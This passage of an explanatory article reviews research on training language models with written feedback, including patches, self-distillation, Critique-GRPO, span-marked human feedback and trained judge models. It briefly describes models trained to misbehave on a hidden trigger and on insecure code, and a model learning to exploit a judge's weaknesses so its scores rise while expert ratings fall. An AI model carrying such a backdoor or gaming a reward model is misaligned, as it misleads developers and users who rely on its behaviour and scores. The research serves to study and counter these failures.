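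They suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the prompt already calls for Spanish, the model can predict Spanish answers without changing its general habits, so training changes those habits less. This also helps explain why the sentence has to be in the input. If the model had to write "I always speak in Spanish" as part of its answer, training would reinforce the habit.

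The developer has to know roughly what to describe, but not always in detail. In one test, some training examples taught the model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared. A prompt that described an evil assistant "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt" largely prevented this, although it did not name the trigger or identify which examples contained it.

Some prompts can bring the behaviour back despite this protection. Protected models trained on insecure code could still misbehave in unrelated conversations when given the prompt "You write insecure code", even though that sentence had not appeared in training. The bank should therefore test its chatbot with rude customers and customers who mention rude staff, as well as with polite ones.

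## Does written feedback on mistakes train a model better than a score?

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of what written feedback can add to a score. A language model has to find the cosine of the angle at the tip of a cone with a ball inside it. The ball touches the cone's base and sides, and its surface area equals the area of the base. The model answers 0, but the right answer is 7/25. A score would record only that the answer was wrong. In a written criticism, GPT-4o locates the mistake in the equation relating the ball's radius to the cone and recommends the formula for a circle inside a triangle.

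Very different mistakes can also get the same score. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who reads fantasy and adventure books. One model recommends finance books, and another recommends fantasy books the customer has already read. Both may score equally badly, but the first needs to learn the customer's tastes and the second needs to avoid repetition.

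Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train a model on scores. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If every answer to a hard question scores 0, the model has nothing to learn from. Written feedback could help it write a correct answer, which it could then learn to give without the feedback.

### A correction that stays with the model

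An early method kept the correction in the model's input. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) worked with a model that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive. If it misread "The tacos were the bomb", a developer could write the patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good."

A patch has a condition, *c*, and a consequence, *q*. For a review *x*, one part of the system estimates the probability *g* that the condition holds. Another part makes a new prediction, *I*, from the review and the consequence. The system combines this with the original prediction, *f*:

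$$g(x,c)\,I(x,q) + [1-g(x,c)]\,f(x)$$

Suppose the original model gives the taco review a 20 per cent chance of being positive, the new prediction is 95 per cent and *g* is 0.9. The combined prediction is then 87.5 per cent. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", *g* should be close to 0, which leaves the original prediction almost unchanged.

Murty and colleagues trained the system once, on artificial examples containing invented words such as "wug". A word's meaning changed from one example to the next, so the system could find it only in the patch. Developers could then add patches without further training. Adding between one and seven patches raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points on two groups of real reviews. Fine-tuning took as many as 100 labelled examples to produce the same improvement.

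Today a developer would probably put the corrective sentence, or patch, in a chatbot's prompt. That worked badly with the 2022 model. Some reviews praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse, and a patch could specify which of the two should decide the label. The model gave the specified label 55.7 per cent of the time with the patch in its prompt, and 79.6 per cent with the full system. Both approaches require someone to keep supplying the patch. Newer methods try to build the correction into the model itself.

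### Learning to give the revised answer first

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used a large model, Qwen3-235B, to criticise the answers of a small one, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama answered a question, Qwen criticised the answer, and Llama tried again with the question, its first answer and the criticism in its input. One approach was to reward good answers on both attempts. On most tasks, this made Llama better at using criticism, but its first answers were about as good as they were after training on scores alone.

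The researchers therefore tried two other training objectives. In self-distillation, Llama learns to produce the revised answer, *y*₁, from the original question alone. Each revision changes the model in the direction

$$\bigl[R(y_1) - \bar{R}_0\bigr]\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

Here *R*(*y*₁) is the revision's score, *R̄*₀ is the average score of the first attempts, and π(*y*₁ | *x*₀) is the probability that the model gives the revised answer without feedback. If the revision scored better than the average first attempt, training makes the model more likely to give it as a first answer.

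The usual method would instead subtract the average score of the revisions. Suppose a quarter of the first attempts are right and all the revisions are. Each revision's score would then equal the revisions' average, so the model would learn nothing from them. Each revision does score 0.75 above the average of the first attempts.

The other objective, feedback modelling, trains Llama to predict the criticism itself. To the usual objective for the two attempts, *J*, it adds a penalty for predicting the criticism *c* badly:

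$$J - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)\bigr]$$

Feedback modelling lets Llama learn from every wrong answer. Before training, Llama solved only 0.1 per cent of one set of puzzles, so scores alone would rarely have helped. Feedback modelling also lets the model criticise its own answers when in use, although the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

The table gives results for first answers, without feedback. The figures for stories are marks out of 10, and the rest are percentages of right answers:

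| Task | Untrained | Scores on one attempt | Scores on both attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

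The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most when the training questions closely resemble the test. It can also get a model to stop repeating one response, such as claiming that every problem is impossible. The matrix puzzles are an exception to their general finding, because rewarding both attempts was enough to raise first-answer accuracy to 95 per cent.

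### Revising only what the model cannot solve

Zhang and colleagues began with questions on which training with scores had failed. After such training, a model called Qwen2.5-7B still got all four of its attempts wrong on 29 per cent of 4,000 training questions. Using eight times as many questions did not noticeably improve its results. The researchers then asked it to revise its failed answers after one of three kinds of feedback:

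| Feedback | Revisions that were right | Questions with at least one right revision |
|---|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, plus the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step criticism by GPT-4o | 36.5% | 55.4% |

Their method, Critique-GRPO, builds these revisions into training:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, and each one gets a score and a criticism.
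2. If all the answers are wrong, the model revises them with the help of the criticisms. The software keeps some of the revisions, favouring right ones.
3. The model learns from the first answers and the chosen revisions together. Each is compared with the average score of the whole group.

As in self-distillation, the model learns to produce the revision from the question alone. But it may contain steps that the model would hardly ever have taken unprompted, and ordinary training would give these little weight. Critique-GRPO therefore replaces a token's probability, *p*, with

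$$\frac{p}{p+\gamma}$$

where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.09, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.83. The first is 50 times less likely than the second, but its weight is only about nine times smaller. Chen and colleagues use the same formula to train a system that recommends products, with a language model playing the customer and writing the feedback. They report better recommendations on three sets of Amazon reviews.

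Zhang and colleagues tested their method on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. These are the average percentages of right answers:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Scores only, best version | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Revision after "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Revision after "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Revision after step-by-step criticism | 47.1 | 68.3 |

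The gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points reported in the paper's abstract compare trained Qwen models with untrained ones. Compared with the best training on scores, step-by-step criticism added 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.8 for Qwen3-8B. Much of that came from two mathematics competitions with 40 and 30 questions. On the 40-question competition, Qwen2.5-7B went from 16 right answers to 25. Across the other six benchmarks, the average gain was 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 for Qwen3-8B.

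Criticism by itself also helped little. Adding GPT-4o's criticisms and one randomly chosen revision per question raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 42.7 to 43.3 per cent. Choosing better revisions raised it to 44.0, and adding the extra weight for unlikely tokens raised it to 47.1.

### Marking the bad passages

Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, which is hard to decide if each has different faults. A long explanation, for example, can be good in one paragraph and bad in the next. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) also asked people to mark the passages they liked or disliked and to give their reasons by ticking boxes or writing comments.

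Suppose a doctor marks two passages in an explanation of the heart patient's result. One wrongly claims that a flat ST segment rules out heart disease, and the other is too vague. The model that wrote the explanation corrects the first passage, then the second. This produces three versions: the original, one with the first correction and one with both. Each version should be better than the one before, so consecutive versions form two preference pairs. Training on these pairs makes the later version in each more likely relative to the earlier one.

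In the study, people marked 277 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to difficult questions about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia pages and research papers. They disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer, which gave 1,303 preference pairs. Judging and marking two answers took 455 seconds, only 36 seconds longer than choosing between them, probably because people had to read both answers carefully either way.

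The researchers then trained versions of the model on different pairs and had people compare the results. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap means that the higher-rated side should win more often:

| Training pairs | Elo rating from people |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| The preferred answer and the rejected one | 1465 |
| The original and its first correction | 1525 |
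| The original and its final version | 1612 |
| Every version and the next | 1634 |

The model trained on step-by-step corrections scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ordinary preferences, so people should prefer its answers about 73 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough because it comes from 263 comparisons on 40 questions, and the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. Training on every step was not significantly better than training on only the original and final versions, so most of the benefit came from correcting the marked faults.

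People seldom marked the same passages in the same answer. CH-Wang and colleagues interpret this as reasonable differences of opinion, since nobody had to find every fault. Still, a model trained on one doctor's marks might learn that doctor's habits. Training was also delicate, as one standard method sometimes caused the model's output to degenerate when the two versions in a pair were nearly identical.

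### Training the judge

Reinforcement learning may need hundreds of thousands of marked answers, more than anyone could mark even at 36 seconds per pair. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) therefore uses the expert's feedback to train a judge, a second language model that scores the answers. The model trained on those scores never receives the expert's text.

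Training against a judge improves the answers at first, but the model may then learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The judge's scores keep rising while the expert's begin to fall. To counter this, the researchers repeatedly collected feedback on the model's latest answers and updated the judge. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories in one task, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments in the other.

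They measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method closed:

$$\frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{expert}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

Each *S* is the expert's average score for the answers: after training with the method, before training, and after training directly on the expert's scores. For stories the gap was 39 points, so closing 35 per cent of it meant gaining about 14. "Fewer reviews" in the table means fewer than direct training required:

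| Help for the judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% of the gap | 39% |
| Guidance in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on less feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Guidance in the prompt used about 3,000 reviews, a 50-fold saving. At ten minutes per review, a human expert would need 500 hours instead of 25,000. But the guidance recovered only about a third of the gap, and for the research plans it was no better than giving the judge no help. Fine-tuning worked much better, although at its largest saving, 20-fold, it recovered about 80 per cent of the gap rather than all of it.

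For the stories, Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the larger fine-tuning run. The model began to exploit this judge within 200 steps of every update. Judges trained on the written feedback without the scores did about as well as those trained on both. This is good evidence for collecting written feedback, but the judge trained on scores alone also produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, which may have made them harder to exploit.

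Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed the stories and Opus 4.5 reviewed the research plans, with no human experts involved. The same models also judged how much of the gap each method had closed. Human readers might not like the stories that Opus 4.1 preferred. The study also covered only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method.

### A second attempt or better advice?

A model that revises its answer gets another attempt as well as advice, so a fair test must separate the two. Song and colleagues replaced Qwen's criticism with a sentence that gave only the verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". With self-distillation, the full criticism led to better first answers than the verdict alone on both the liar puzzles and MATH500.

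In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, revising after the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect", which contains no more information than a score of 0, produced 2.0 of the 4.4 points gained by Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 of the 3.8 gained by Qwen3-8B. The content of the step-by-step criticism therefore accounts for roughly the rest, a little over half of the gain. More detailed criticisms, averaging 2,079 tokens, gave slightly worse results than those averaging 683.

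### How good does the critic have to be?

The critic that Song and colleagues used was about 29 times larger than the learner, so some of the benefit could have come from its greater knowledge. But the critic does not have to be stronger than the learner, at least in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues got almost the same result when Qwen3-8B criticised its own answers (68.1 per cent) as when GPT-4o criticised them (68.3 per cent). For training Qwen2.5-7B, a specialised critic with seven billion parameters did slightly better than GPT-4o (48.0 per cent against 47.1 per cent).

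A critic can also give away the solution. GPT-4o's criticism of the cone problem ends with an outline of the correct method and the answer, 7/25. The researchers describe the critic as working from the question and the model's answer, so GPT-4o probably solved the problem itself. Its criticism is close to a worked solution, which a model trained on scores never receives. The final answer alone was less useful than the full criticism, so the model was not simply copying the answer. Training on worked solutions did much worse, at 33.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but that training used imitation without reinforcement learning. A closer comparison would give the model a worked solution after each failure and then let it try again.

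Criticism by a language model seems to add little computation to training. For Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-GRPO took 245 GPU-hours, compared with 240 for training on scores. For Qwen3-8B, it took 315, compared with 296. These figures presumably leave out GPT-4o's computation, which runs on other companies' hardware. A cardiologist's time would cost far more than a language model's criticism.

Wrong criticism can make a model worse. When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the criticisms, the model's output became erratic and its accuracy fell. This was an extreme test, since a real critic would be wrong only some of the time. The swap may also have reversed the scores, because the critic's verdict determines the score in one version of the method. If software checks each revision against a known answer instead, a bad criticism will usually only waste an attempt.

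The heart patient's doctor may have no such check when she criticises an explanation. If she wrongly insists that a flat ST segment rules out heart disease, the model will revise its explanation to agree with her, and training will then make the model more likely to repeat the mistake with other patients. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to need filtering because it can be noisy or subjective. Before training on her criticisms, the clinic could have a second cardiologist review them and compare the revised diagnoses with later test results.
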